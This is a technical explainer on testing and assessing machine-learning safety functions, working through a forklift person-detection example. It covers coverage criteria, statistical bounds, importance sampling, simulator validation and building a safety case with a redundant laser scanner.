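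*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) gives an example of factors interacting in a network. In a scene with a white car and a pedestrian in white trousers, the network detected the pedestrian but not the car. With a different type of car in the same position, it detected the car but missed the pedestrian. These few images show that a network may miss a person because of another object in the scene, but they can't show how common such effects are. Both works recommend combining this kind of coverage with random tests, because a failure may depend on more factors than the tests cover in combination.

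Pairwise coverage also depends on how the testers divide the factors, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) explains for models that answer questions about images. If the forklift's testers merged posture and the share hidden into one factor with 16 values, covering every pair would take at least 16 × 5 = 80 tests instead of 25. In return, the tests would include every combination of posture, share hidden and any one other factor. Readers therefore need the list of factors to interpret a claim of "100% pairwise coverage".

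### Several images for each combination

A single image is weak evidence about a combination. If the network misses 20% of crouching workers in dim light, it still has an 80% chance of passing one test with such a worker. The zero-failure bound shows how the evidence improves with more images:

| Different images without a miss | 95% upper bound on the miss rate in that combination |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
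| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The images have to differ in ways the six factors don't specify, such as the worker's build, the camera angle and the objects nearby. The bound also applies only to the mixture of images the testers produced, so if they used ten digital models of people, it gives little information about people who look different.

The campaign needs about 37,000 images, at 299 for each of the 125 triple-covering tests, compared with 1.9 million for all 6,400 combinations. A 1% bound on the miss rate is still a thousand times the forklift's limit of one miss in 100,000. A campaign of this size can find conditions in which the network performs badly, but it can't show that the network meets the limit.

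### Deciding whether a test has passed

The testers know the correct answer when they place a mannequin in the aisle themselves or use a simulator, which records the exact position of every object. They may not know it for images recorded in ordinary use. ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering — Software testing* (2020) calls this lack of a test oracle the main challenge in testing AI-based systems.

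Even in a staged scene, "the forklift stops" is too vague an expected result. It should be a measurable condition, such as standing still at least half a metre from the person. Testers should check this condition separately from whether the forklift completes its job, because a forklift that almost hits someone can still deliver its pallet and would pass a test that checked only the delivery. *EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated robot arms by injecting faults, such as a delayed command or an altered instruction. In one run, "place the container on the plate" was changed to "place the plate on the container". The robot released the container in the wrong place, which was a safety violation, but it later completed the original task and the final check reported success. Of the 1,661 valid runs with injected faults in the paper's main comparison, 281 completed the task despite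 a safety violation.

Metamorphic testing is useful when testers don't know the correct answers but do know how two answers should be related. For example, a mirror image of an aisle contains a person if and only if the original does, so the network should give the same answer for both. Suppose the testers mirror 10,000 unlabelled images and the network changes its answer for 40 of them. One answer in each of those pairs must be wrong, so the testers know, without labelling any images, that the network made at least 40 mistakes.

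The real number may be much higher, because the network can miss a worker in both versions and still pass. The relation also has to be true. Making an image slightly darker shouldn't change the answer, but if the testers make it so dark that nobody could see the worker, a changed answer doesn't prove a mistake. Metamorphic testing mainly addresses the stability criterion, and it can't reveal that the data contain no one in a wheelchair.

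Testers can also use back-to-back testing, in which they run a second implementation on the same images and investigate every disagreement. Here too, a laser scanner is a better comparison than a network trained on the same data. Comparing a retrained network with its predecessor still helps testers decide which images to examine first, although it doesn't show which network is right.

### Simulation, test track and real operation

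Clause 9.4 of TR 5469 treats virtual and physical tests as complementary. For the forklift, the work could be divided like this:

| Setting | Suitable tests | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Every triple with many variations, scenes too dangerous to stage, injected hardware faults | Differences between simulated and real images or motion |
| Test track | Every pair with a mannequin, each repeated several times | Cost, and differences between a mannequin and a person |
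| Real operation | Supervised driving among workers | Few dangerous situations, and little control over them |

Track tests can reveal delays that a simulator omits. At 2 metres per second, the forklift travels another 40 centimetres during a 0.2-second delay between detection and braking. A simulator without this delay could record a safe stop half a metre from the worker when the real forklift would stop 10 centimetres away.

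The testers can introduce the real equipment gradually. Using the same simulated scenes each time, they first run the network on an ordinary computer, then the forklift's complete software, and then that software on the forklift's processor. If the forklift stops in the first two tests but not in the third, the processor or its connections are the likely cause.

Before relying on the results, the testers have to check the simulator itself. The clause lists four qualities:

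- **Fitness for purpose.** The simulator covers the conditions that matter. If the forklift never worked in the dark, nobody would need to check how well the simulated camera handled darkness.
- **Capability.** The tests can reveal the faults in question. A simulated camera with a perfectly clean lens can't show what happens when rain falls on it.
- **Correctness.** The simulator's code carries out its mathematical models properly.
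- **Accuracy.** The results agree with reality. The testers can check the models of the camera, the surroundings and the vehicle separately before checking them together.

To check the simulator's accuracy, the testers can stage the 25 pairwise scenes on the track and reproduce them in the simulator. They need to compare the results scene by scene. If the network misses mannequins in fog on the track but in glare in the simulator, the overall miss rates might match even though the simulator is wrong about both conditions.

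Agreement in these scenes supports using the simulator for similar scenes more than for conditions that nobody has staged. Images that look realistic to people are also not enough, because they can still lack the camera noise that affects the network.

### When to stop and what to do after a failure

TR 5469 includes predetermined stopping criteria in its warehouse platform example. The forklift's testers might decide to stop when

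- every pair has passed ten times on the track;
- every triple has passed with 299 different images in simulation;
- no failure remains unexplained;
- a fixed period of supervised operation has revealed no new factor.

The rule for ending the campaign should require more than passing every test, because the developers could keep retraining the network on the failed scenes until it passed them. If the testers can't find enough data for some combination, Annex C allows them to relax the coverage target, but they must record the gap and check that combination individually when they test the complete system.

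When a test fails, the testers first check that it was valid, because the mannequin may have fallen over or the lamp may have been brighter than planned. In their main comparison, Tian and colleagues discarded 85 of their method's 600 tests because they couldn't confirm that the tests were valid. In some, for example, the intended fault had not taken effect. Counting the discarded tests as passes would have made the robots look safer than the evidence justified.

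Next, the testers repeat the test to see whether the failure recurs. Tian and colleagues repeated each of eight selected runs ten times, with different random choices by the robot's control program. All 80 repetitions reproduced the original safety-relevant behaviour. Failures on real equipment may be harder to reproduce, so the testers should save the camera images, the software version and the timing of every command.

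They can then look for the cause by changing one factor at a time. Suppose the network misses a crouching worker in grey overalls in dim light, with rain at the door, 6 metres away and half hidden. The testers run six more tests, each changing one of these factors. If a white coat and bright light each restore detection but the other four changes don't, the combination of grey overalls and dim light is the likely cause. The testers should confirm this with several images.

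How the developers correct a failure depends on its cause. They add data if images were missing, replace the label if it was wrong, and change the ordinary software if the brake command came late. After retraining, they have to repeat the whole campaign. They should keep the failed scene as a permanent test but judge the retrained network on new images of the same combination of conditions.

### Structured and random selection at equal budgets

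If the forklift's testers chose 25 scenes at random, giving each value of a factor the same chance, they would cover about 74% of the 281 pairs on average. They would need about 170 random scenes for a 95% chance of covering all of them. The extra 145 scenes would add little time in a simulator, but they would take more than 72 hours on a track at half an hour each.

Coverage is useful only if it helps find failures. *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (2018) reported that random tests reached only 2.28% and 1.18% on one measure of neuron-pair coverage in two networks, but neuron coverage is a poor guide to finding defects.

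Tian and colleagues compared selection methods more directly, using six tasks, two trained control programs and eight types of fault, which gave 74 workable combinations. Each method had 600 tests, in five campaigns of 120. EAST checked that each planned test made sense, removed duplicates and spread the tests across the combinations. The random method drew from valid fault settings, and the rule-based method always took the first applicable fault with a typical setting. EAST fixed its tests and their order in advance, unlike an automated failure search, which uses earlier results to choose the next test.

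| | EAST | Random | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid tests out of 600 | 515 | 546 | 600 |
| Combinations targeted in each campaign, out of 74 | 74 | 59 to 63 | 12 |
| Combinations with a valid test in each campaign | 63 | 53 to 59 | 12 |
| Share of valid tests with a safety failure | 35.3% | 36.1% | 41.3% |
| Different kinds of safety failure | 27 | 39 | 8 |

EAST covered more combinations than random selection but did not find more failures. The 95% interval for the difference in failure rate (EAST minus random) was −2.2 to +0.6 percentage points. Random selection found 12 more kinds of failure than EAST, possibly because it varied the settings more from one campaign to the next, though the experiment didn't test this. The rule-based method had the highest failure rate but found the fewest kinds, because it kept returning to the same 12 combinations. A high failure count can therefore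 come from finding the same few problems repeatedly.

These results come from robot arms in one simulator, and EAST selected faults instead of covering pairs of lighting and clothing values. They still give the forklift's testers a reason to use both methods. The testers can run the 25 pairwise scenes to test every listed pair, then use the rest of the budget for random scenes that may reveal other kinds of failure.

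### The factor nobody listed

The six factors leave out the colour of the background. The network might miss workers in grey overalls in front of a grey door. If every test scene had a white wall behind the worker, the testers could run all 6,400 combinations and report 100% coverage without finding this problem.

Varying the images within each combination can expose such a gap. Suppose the network misses 12 of 299 upright workers in grey overalls in bright light. The listed factors are the same in all 299 images, so something else must explain the misses. If all 12 missed workers appear with a grey door, the testers have found the missing factor. They can find it only if some of the images include grey doors, which is a good reason to vary scenery that nobody expects to matter.

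Adding a background factor with five values raises the number of combinations from 6,400 to 32,000, but the minimum number of tests needed to cover all triples of values rises only from 100 to 125. Testers can therefore include factors that may turn out to be irrelevant.

Annex C of TR 5469 suggests places to look for factors before testing starts, including hazard lists for similar machines, failures of earlier systems, discussions with users and unusual cases from early trials. For example, warehouse workers may know that people sometimes sit on the floor behind the shelves to eat lunch, which an engineer might never consider.

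Clause 9.5 recommends adding reported incidents to the test scenarios once the system is in use. If the warehouse starts wrapping pallets in reflective film and the forklift then brakes late, the testers add the film as a new factor. But they can only do this if someone notices and reports the incident. If the network misses a worker who steps aside in time, the testers may never hear about it, so the forklift should also record cases where its laser scanner detects an obstacle that the network doesn't.

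Language and vision models may help search for gaps in the tests. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) proposes using a language model to turn a written requirement into several precise interpretations. Engineers would then accept or reject examples that distinguish them. For the forklift, "stop for anyone in its path" might cover only people already in front of it, or also people about to step out from behind a shelf. Choosing between these interpretations could reveal a whole group of missing tests.

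They also propose measuring coverage with a vision-language model, which converts images and captions into lists of numbers that a program can compare. An image counts as covering the feature "a person in grey in front of a grey door" if it is similar enough to that caption. Testers could search thousands of unlabelled images this way and find that hardly any show such a scene. They could also search videos of past accidents for situations missing from the campaign.

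A person or another model still has to suggest the caption. The vision-language model may also fail to detect the same poorly visible worker that the forklift's network misses. Mavridou and colleagues acknowledge that such models struggle with complex spatial relationships, which could include a person partly hidden behind a pallet. They present the system as a research idea and don't compare it with other ways of finding missing factors.

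## Estimating failure probability from structured tests

People crouch, lie down and stand in glare far more often in the structured tests than in the warehouse, so the share of tests that the forklift fails doesn't estimate how often it will fail in real use. The developers can still correct the problems that the tests revealed, which may make the forklift more reliable, and they can estimate its failure probability by reweighting the results to match warehouse conditions.

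### The chance of finding a failure

Testers often divide the possible inputs into groups and take some tests from each, which researchers call partition testing. Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, compared this with drawing the same number of tests at random from all the inputs. If a share θ of the inputs causes a failure, the probability that *n* random tests find at least one failure is

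1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ

With groups, each group has its own failure share and its own number of tests, and the probability is

1 − (1 − θ₁)^n₁ × (1 − θ₂)^n₂ × …

Suppose the network misses the person in 10% of the possible scenes, and the testers have time for ten tests. They divide the scenes into two groups and run five tests in each:

| Where the failures are | Ten random tests find one | Five tests per group find one |
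|---|---|---|
| All in one of two equal groups | 65% | 67% |
| All in a small group with 10% of the scenes | 65% | 100% |
| All in a large group with 90% of the scenes | 65% | 45% |

Weyuker and Jeng proved that running the same number of tests in each of several equal-sized groups, as in the first row, never does worse than random selection. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, describe an extension to groups of any size, which allocates tests in proportion to group size. In the third row, nine tests in the large group and one in the small group would raise the chance from 45% to just over 65%, slightly better than random selection.

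"Random" in these comparisons means every input is equally likely, whereas statistical testing follows the operational profile. Chen and colleagues defend the simpler, equal weighting partly because developers of new software often don't know the profile.

Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, found in simulations that dividing the inputs made surprisingly little difference to the chance of revealing a failure. In one series, random testing was always at least 80% as likely as partition testing to reveal one. They concluded that partition testing gains its advantage from extra tests where failures are likely, and proposed "suspicion testing", which concentrates on suspect code, such as code that failed an inspection or that the least experienced programmer wrote. The forklift's testers could similarly concentrate on scenes whose labels people disagreed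 about. Nair, James and colleagues (1998), in *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies*, viewed partition testing more favourably and disputed some of the earlier conclusions about its inefficiency.

### Reliability after the corrections

Finding more failures doesn't always make a product more reliable. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) compared methods by the failure probability that remains after developers have corrected every failure found. They counted failure regions rather than faults, because programmers may disagree about what the fault was. A failure region is a set of inputs that one correction fixes.

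If region *i* causes a failure in a share *qᵢ* of real uses, and each test has a probability *dᵢ* of hitting it, the expected failure probability after *T* tests is

q₁ × (1 − d₁)^T + q₂ × (1 − d₂)^T + …

When testers sample tests from operational use, *dᵢ* equals *qᵢ*, so they tend to find the most frequent failures first. Testers who look for faults hope to make *dᵢ* much larger than *qᵢ*, but the benefit depends on which regions they raise it for.

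Suppose the forklift has 50 rare weaknesses, each responsible for one missed person in ten million encounters, and one common weakness responsible for one in 20,000. Together they cause 55 misses per million encounters, and the limit is 10. A structured campaign that finds and corrects all 50 rare weaknesses reduces the rate only to 50 per million. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare", because the testers keep finding failures but the product hardly improves. Correcting the common weakness alone would reduce the rate to 5 per million. Testing on encounters sampled from use would find that weakness within 60,000 encounters with 95% probability.

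Their numerical example shows how good a tester's judgement has to be. A program fails in 1.5% of uses. One large failure region accounts for 1 percentage point of this, and five small ones account for 0.1 points each. The target is a failure probability of at most 1%, so the developers must remove either the large region or all five small ones. They have six tests and, in a structured campaign, aim one at each region. The test aimed at the large region has only a 1% chance of hitting it.

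| How the testers choose six tests | Chance of finding any failure | Chance of meeting the target |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling from use | 9% | 6% |
| Structured, certain to find each small region | 100% | 100% |
| Structured, 70% likely to find each small region | 99.8% | 18% |
| Structured, 50% likely to find each small region | 97% | 4% |
| Structured, certain to find four small regions and 1% likely to find the fifth | 100% | 2% |

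The testers in the last two rows almost always find a problem, but they are less likely to meet the target than testers who sample their tests from operational use.

Which method is better can also change as testing continues. In another of their examples, a program starts with 29 expected failures in 10,000 uses. After 400 tests, structured testing has reduced this to 22.6 and sampling from use to 25.0. The two methods are equal after about 1,318 tests. After 10,000 tests, sampling from use has reduced the figure to 7, but structured testing only to 19, because it almost never hits the remaining small regions.

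For a single small failure region, structured testing does better if *d* times the number of structured tests exceeds *q* times the number of tests from use that the same money would buy. If the forklift's testers can label 60 recorded encounters in the time it takes to stage one scene, the staged scene has to be more than 60 times as likely as a recorded encounter to reveal the problem. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* raises the same issue for tools that analyse a program before choosing tests, since the analysis takes time that could be used to run more tests.

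These calculations by Frankl and colleagues all assume that testers notice every failure and that a correction introduces no new ones. Retraining a network can easily violate the second assumption.

Looking for faults may be the only practical way to improve a very reliable system, because tests drawn from use almost never fail. Hamlet and Taylor also consider partition testing the only way to address rare catastrophic failures. But a campaign without failures is weak evidence of reliability. They calculate that one successful test in each of 100 groups gives high confidence only that the failure probability is below about one in 25.

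### Weighting each condition by its share of use

If the testers know how often each condition occurs, they can weight its result by its share of use, as in stratified fault injection, and get a stratified estimate for the warehouse:

estimated miss rate = w₁ × x₁ ÷ n₁ + w₂ × x₂ ÷ n₂ + …

Here *w* is a condition's share of use, *x* the number of misses and *n* the number of tests. Within each condition, the tests still have to be a random sample of what happens there. If the true miss rate in condition *i* is *pᵢ*, the variance of the estimate is

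w₁² × p₁ × (1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + w₂² × p₂ × (1 − p₂) ÷ n₂ + …

*Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), written for the European Space Agency's suppliers, shows why testers might test a rare condition more often than it occurs in use. Suppose a system fails only under a condition that makes up 1% of use, and fails 10% of the time under that condition. If testers run 1,000 tests in proportion to use, only ten cover the condition, and there is a 35% chance that none of them fails. If they instead run 100 tests of the condition and reweight the result to reflect actual use, they have about a 90% chance of seeing between 6 and 15 failures, which gives a much steadier estimate.

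A trained network may well have such a condition. The introduction to TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, warns that continued learning can overemphasise common data and overlook extreme but critical conditions. Suppose the forklift's testers divide encounters into an ordinary condition and a rare one, such as a person in strong glare:

| | Ordinary | Rare |
|---|---|---|
| Share of use | 99% | 1% |
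| Tests | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Misses | 0 | 5 |
| Observed misses per million tests | 0 | 500 |
| Contribution to the estimate, per million encounters | 0 | 5 |
| 95% upper bound on the contribution | 30 | 10.5 |

The estimate is 5 misses per million encounters, half the forklift's limit of 10. Dividing the five misses by all 110,000 tests would have given 45 per million, which is too high because the rare condition makes up 9% of the tests but only 1% of use.

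The variance formula makes this estimate look far more certain than it is. If the testers use the observed rates in place of the true ones, the ordinary condition adds nothing to the variance, because its observed rate is zero. The rare condition gives a standard deviation of 2.2 per million, so the usual 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 9.4 per million, entirely below the limit. But this calculation assumes that the miss rate in ordinary encounters is zero because 100,000 tests produced no misses. By the rule of three, the true rate there could be 30 per million, and because ordinary encounters make up 99% of the total, they would then add about 30 per million to the overall rate.

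A cautious way to combine the two conditions is to calculate a 97.5% bound for each and add them. The chance that either bound is too low is then at most 5%. The bounds are 36.5 and 11.7 per million. Their sum is about 48 per million, nearly five times the limit.

### Where the next tests should go

To support a claim about the failure rate, the testers mainly need more ordinary encounters, even though all five misses occurred in the rare condition. Another 100,000 tests in the rare condition, with the same miss rate, would lower the combined bound from 48 to 43 per million. Another 100,000 ordinary tests with no misses would lower it to 30. Concentrating on the rare condition makes sense if the testers are looking for the cause of the misses.

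Getting the bound below 10 without changing the network would take roughly 1.2 million ordinary tests without a miss and 68,000 tests in the rare condition at the present miss rate. If the developers instead retrain the network to handle glare, the rare condition may stop contributing, but they will have to repeat the ordinary tests.

A standard statistical rule for getting the most precise estimate is to allocate tests in proportion to

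w × √(p × (1 − p))

and, if costs differ, to divide this by the square root of the cost of one test. The guide by Strigini and Littlewood has the variance in place of the standard deviation, and gives expensive conditions more tests instead of fewer, which appears to be a mistake. If the forklift's true miss rate were one in a million in ordinary encounters and 500 in a million in rare ones, the standard rule would still allocate 82% of the tests to ordinary encounters. But testers who entered the observed rate of zero would allocate none.

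When no test fails in any condition, oversampling doesn't improve the bound at all. For very small miss rates, a test with no misses has at least a 5% chance only if n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + … is at most about three. The worst case puts all the possible failures in the condition with the fewest tests relative to its share of use. The bound is therefore

3 × the largest value of w ÷ n

This is smallest when the number of tests for each condition is proportional to its use. Strigini and Littlewood similarly advise that leaving the operational profile unchanged may be best if developers expect very high reliability and will accept the software only after a failure-free test.

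### Importance sampling

Testers don't have to divide encounters into a few fixed conditions. A simulator can draw difficult encounters more often than they occur, and then give each one a weight to compensate. This method is called importance sampling. If encounter *x* has probability *P(x)* in use and *q(x)* in the simulator, its weight is

W(x) = P(x) ÷ q(x)

The estimated miss rate is the sum of the weights of the missed encounters, divided by the total number of encounters simulated. The method works because an encounter that the simulator draws ten times too often counts a tenth as much each time.

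Suppose 1% of the people the forklift encounters step out from behind a shelf, and 10% of encounters take place in dim light, independently of this. The testers set both probabilities to 50% in the simulator and run 10,000 encounters:

| Encounter | Share of use | Share of simulation | Weight | Misses | Weighted misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps out, dim | 0.1% | 25% | 0.004 | 20 | 0.080 |
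| Steps out, bright | 0.9% | 25% | 0.036 | 1 | 0.036 |
| In full view, dim | 9.9% | 25% | 0.396 | 0 | 0 |
| In full view, bright | 89.1% | 25% | 3.564 | 0 | 0 |

The unweighted miss rate is 21 in 10,000, or 2,100 per million. The weighted total is 0.116, which gives an estimate of 11.6 per million.

A single miss of someone in full view in bright light would have added 356 per million to the estimate. Such encounters make up most of the forklift's work, but the simulator ran only about 2,500 of them, so the estimate of 11.6 per million depends on the network almost never failing in them. If the testers have some other reason to believe this, importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of tests. The ideal simulator would draw only encounters that end in a miss, in proportion to how often they occur, but to build it the testers would already have to know every failure and the probability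 they were trying to estimate.

### Searching for failures automatically

A search program can look for failures without anyone listing the difficult conditions first. It simulates an encounter between a forklift and a person, measures how close the forklift came to hitting the person, and changes the encounter to bring them closer. It might delay the person's first step by a tenth of a second or dim the light. After thousands of attempts, it may find combinations of conditions that nobody would have thought of.

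A program that searches for failures may find many that are extremely unlikely. In a test of a forklift, for example, a program that controls a person's movements can make them dodge back and forth in front of the forklift until it hits them. Adaptive stress testing, which Ritchie Lee and colleagues introduced in 2015 for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, addresses this by including probability in the search. The program receives a reward for reaching a failure and a penalty for each unlikely event on the way, usually in proportion to the negative logarithm of the event's probability. Four independent events with a probability of one in ten each have a combined probability of one in 10,000. If they lead to a collision, the program therefore receives a higher score than if it causes the collision through one event with a probability of one in a million.

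The search is meant to find the most likely path to a failure, so that developers know what to correct first. The forklift's failure rate is the combined probability of all paths to failure, not just the most likely one. If that path has a probability of one in ten million and 1,000 other failure paths are equally likely, failures occur about once in 10,000 encounters.

The number of failures found is even less informative. Suppose a search runs 1,000 simulations and finds 200 misses, all involving slightly different workers in grey overalls in front of a grey door. Another 1,000 simulations might find 500 more of the same. The share of failures depends on how well the search works and how long it continues after finding the first miss. To reweight the misses, the testers would need to know how likely the program was to choose each encounter. They often can't calculate that probability when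 the search uses earlier results to choose its next attempt.

The testers can instead use the search to design an importance sample. They have the simulator generate the encounters it found more often, fix all the probabilities, and then run a fresh set of tests. Misses from the search don't count towards the estimate.

### Dense reinforcement learning

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) combines learning with importance sampling to test automated cars. In the simulator, the surrounding vehicles normally behave like those in recorded traffic. At selected moments, a neural network makes one of them do something dangerous, such as cutting in. The network learns when to do this through reinforcement learning, adjusting its behaviour by trial and error to increase a reward.

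Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly here because crashes are so rare that nearly all the training data contain no useful information. Feng and colleagues therefore discarded every moment when no crash was possible soon afterwards, and joined up the rest. In a preliminary experiment, they trained the program to cause as many crashes as possible by controlling the eight nearest vehicles. The new method discarded 99.3% of the time steps and learned to cause crashes, whereas the ordinary method made no progress.

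Estimating a crash rate required a different reward. It penalised crashes with large weights, because these make the estimate vary most from one set of tests to the next. The main simulation involved a car driving 400 metres on a two-lane highway:

| | Recorded traffic behaviour | Learned dangerous behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Tests run | 234 million | 3.15 million |
| Unweighted crashes per million tests | 0.158 | 3,210 |
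| Tests needed to estimate the rate to within 30% | 190 million | 91,000 on average |

The car crashed about 20,000 times as often in the dangerous traffic, but after weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the experiment. The number of tests fell from 190 million to 91,000, a speed-up of about 2,100 times. For a busy roundabout in Germany, it fell by a similar factor, from 8.9 million to 3,760. Feng and colleagues claim speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times across all their experiments. These ratios compare numbers of tests and leave out the computing needed to train the surrounding vehicles.

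The check against recorded traffic used 234 million tests, but at 0.158 crashes per million, these contained only about 37 crashes. The benchmark is therefore uncertain by roughly a third in either direction. The check could reveal an error by a factor of two in the overall rate, but not one of 10%, and it is even less able to reveal errors in the rates for individual types of crash.

Feng and colleagues also tested a real Lincoln running the open-source driving software Autoware on a highway track and an urban track in Michigan. The surrounding vehicles existed only in a simulation synchronised with the car's movements. This method tests the car's driving without risking a collision, but it can't test whether the car's sensors would detect real vehicles in the same positions.

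Michigan Engineering (2023) announced the method as a way to make testing a thousand times faster, and Feng suggested extending it to medical robots and aerospace systems. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) treats the rarity of dangerous events as a general obstacle to making automated cars safe with deep learning.

### Wrong weights, missed failures and unrealistic simulators

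The weights are only as accurate as the model of real use. In importance sampling, errors in the model can multiply, because a journey's weight is the product of the ratios at each moment the simulator altered. If the model overstates the probability of the real behaviour by 20% at each of ten moments, the weight is about six times its correct value.

If the traffic model is wrong, comparing the accelerated tests with ordinary simulation, as Feng and colleagues did, can't reveal the error, because both use the same model and would give the same wrong crash rate. To find the error, the developers need to check the model against records of real traffic behaviour that they didn't use to build it.

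A failure region that the simulator never samples contributes nothing to the estimate, however common it is in use. If the simulator samples the region very rarely, most sets of tests will contain no failure from it, and the estimate will usually be too low while its calculated uncertainty looks small. Feng and colleagues observed a related problem when they trained the surrounding vehicles in the same traffic that those vehicles were learning to create. The resulting tests underestimated the crash rate. In their experiments, training the vehicles in traffic that followed a separate, fixed rule solved the problem.

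Strigini and Littlewood warn that altering the test profile on a wrong hunch can do more harm than good. They note that research has shown many accepted signs of "high-risk" software to be misleading.

The forklift's testers can guard against missed regions by drawing half of the simulated encounters from the model of ordinary use and half from the difficult cases. No encounter can then have a weight above two, and the simulator still draws every modelled situation at least half as often as it occurs. The testers still need about 300,000 ordinary encounters without a miss to rule out a common weakness that the difficult cases don't include. Running that many may be practical in a simulator.

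It doesn't help with differences between the simulator and the warehouse. Strigini and Littlewood describe a program that receives messages from its surroundings and chooses between them when several arrive at once. If the simulator runs slower than real time, the messages arrive further apart, and the program rarely has to choose. A slow simulator could hide the forklift's low-battery fault in the same way.

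The simulated images are a greater concern, because the forklift's most likely failure is failing to recognise a person. If the network detects a simulated person but would miss the real one, no weight can correct the result. Staging some of the scenes with a real forklift would reveal large differences. But even if 1,000 staged scenes all matched their simulations, they would show with 95% confidence only that such misses occur in fewer than three scenes in 1,000, and that upper bound is 300 times the forklift's limit.

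## From test results to a safety claim

The forklift's developers now have several incomplete pieces of evidence: a calculated failure rate for the processor, records of code reviews, results from staged scenes, and a confidence bound on the network's misses. To claim that the forklift is safe enough to work among people, they have to show how these pieces together support that claim. They may also add a separate protection so that they have less to prove about the network.

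### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, note that safety cases typically divide the argument into domains, such as requirements, hardware, software and timing, and then argue for the required level of evidence in each. The forklift's main claims might be:

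| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The electronics seldom fail dangerously | FMEDA and fault injection | 10 FIT for the processor |
| The ordinary software passes on every brake command | Hazard analysis, reviews and code coverage | An assessor's judgement |
| The network detects people in conditions known to be difficult | Structured campaign | A miss rate below 1% in each tested combination |
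| The network seldom misses anyone in ordinary work | Statistical test | At most one miss in 100,000, with 95% confidence |
| The test encounters resemble those in the warehouse | Observation of the warehouse | Estimated share of each condition |

The claim about ordinary work depends on the claim that the test resembles it. If the observers never visited the night shift, the bound of one in 100,000 doesn't apply there, however many encounters the test included. The processor's failure rate would be unaffected. A good safety case states these dependencies so that an assessor can see which conclusions fail if an assumption is wrong.

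The failure rates of separate parts can be added, and the forklift's allowance of 1,000 FIT relies on this. But the developers can't convert everything to failures per hour and add it up, because the reviews of the ordinary software don't produce a failure rate. Entering zero would mean claiming that the software is perfect, and any other figure would be a guess.

The available figures also mix estimates with upper limits. Suppose the developers give the network half of the allowance and test it on 600,000 encounters without a miss, which supports an upper limit of 500 FIT with 95% confidence. Adding the processor's estimated 10 FIT gives 510, which is neither an estimate of the total failure rate nor a 95% upper limit on it. The developers could use upper limits for both, but each would need 97.5% confidence to keep the risk that either is wrong to no more than 5%.

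Some of the evidence overlaps. A 3-million-hour test of the complete forklift would cover the electronics, the ordinary software and the network together, so adding the processor's 10 FIT to the result would count its failures twice. The developers still need the 10 FIT calculation, because at that rate they could expect only 0.03 dangerous processor failures in 3 million hours, too few for the test to measure.

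The structured tests mainly help the developers check the assumptions behind the other evidence. Passing another hundred structured test scenes wouldn't raise the confidence level from 95% to 96%. But if the network misses everyone who lies on the floor, the developers can't rely on the statistical test's bound until they find out how often people lie there and whether that test included any of them.

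### Adding a laser scanner

A laser scanner measures the distance to nearby objects, and a simple program can stop the forklift when something is too close. If the scanner and the network can each apply the brake, the forklift hits someone only if both miss that person:

P(both miss) = P(network misses) × P(scanner misses, given that the network misses)

Suppose the scanner misses one person in 100, whether or not the network detects them. The network can then miss up to one in 1,000, because 1/1,000 × 1/100 is the forklift's limit of 1/100,000. By the zero-failure bound, the developers need about 3,000 failure-free encounters to support that miss rate, instead of 300,000. At one encounter every ten hours, that is about 3.4 years of driving for one forklift instead of 342.

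They also have to support the scanner's figure, which takes about 300 encounters without a miss. At 97.5% confidence for each claim, the required numbers of encounters rise to about 3,700 and 370, which is still a large saving.

The saving depends on how often the scanner misses the particular people whom the network misses:

| Scanner's miss rate among people the network misses | Permitted miss rate for the network | Failure-free encounters needed |
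|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

If the developers assume 1% but the true figure is 10%, and the network misses one person in 1,000, the forklift will fail to stop for one person in 10,000, which is ten times the limit.

The network and the scanner can miss the same people even if they share no parts. Suppose 1% of the people in the warehouse are half hidden behind pallets. The network misses 10% of these people and nobody else. The scanner also misses 10% of them, and about 0.9% of everyone else. Overall, the network misses one person in 1,000 and the scanner one in 100, as the developers assumed. But both miss the same person in 1% × 10% × 10% of encounters, or one in 10,000. This happens even if the two fail independently within the half-hidden group, because the same people are difficult for both to detect.

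Separately written versions of a program also tend to fail together, as Knight and Leveson's experiment showed. Using several versions can still help. Burns and Littlewood point out that majority voting among three versions brought considerable average benefits in the same experiment. In the forklift, even if the scanner misses 10% of the people the network misses, the combination misses only a tenth as many people as the network alone.

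Shared parts need separate attention because the second sensor does not help if the brake fails, or if a power cut disables both sensors without applying the brake. Engineers can include these hardware failures through the beta factor, but it wouldn't account for people who are hard to see.

### Testing whether both miss the same people

The testers can't identify any dependence from the 3,000 failure-free encounters, because the network didn't miss anyone in them. They need to collect cases where the network missed someone and check in how many of them the scanner detected the person.

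To show with 95% confidence that the scanner misses at most 1% of the people the network misses, testers need about 300 people whom the network missed and the scanner detected. If the network misses one person in 1,000, collecting 300 misses takes about 300,000 encounters. That many encounters would be enough to test the complete forklift without considering the two sensors separately.

A different division doesn't help. If the network misses a share *p* of people and the scanner misses a share *c* of those, the testers need about 3 ÷ *c* network misses, and each takes 1 ÷ *p* encounters to find. The total is

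3 ÷ (p × c)

which is always three divided by the target for the two together. This agrees with Burns and Littlewood, who describe evaluating the dependence as essentially as difficult as assessing the whole system as a black box.

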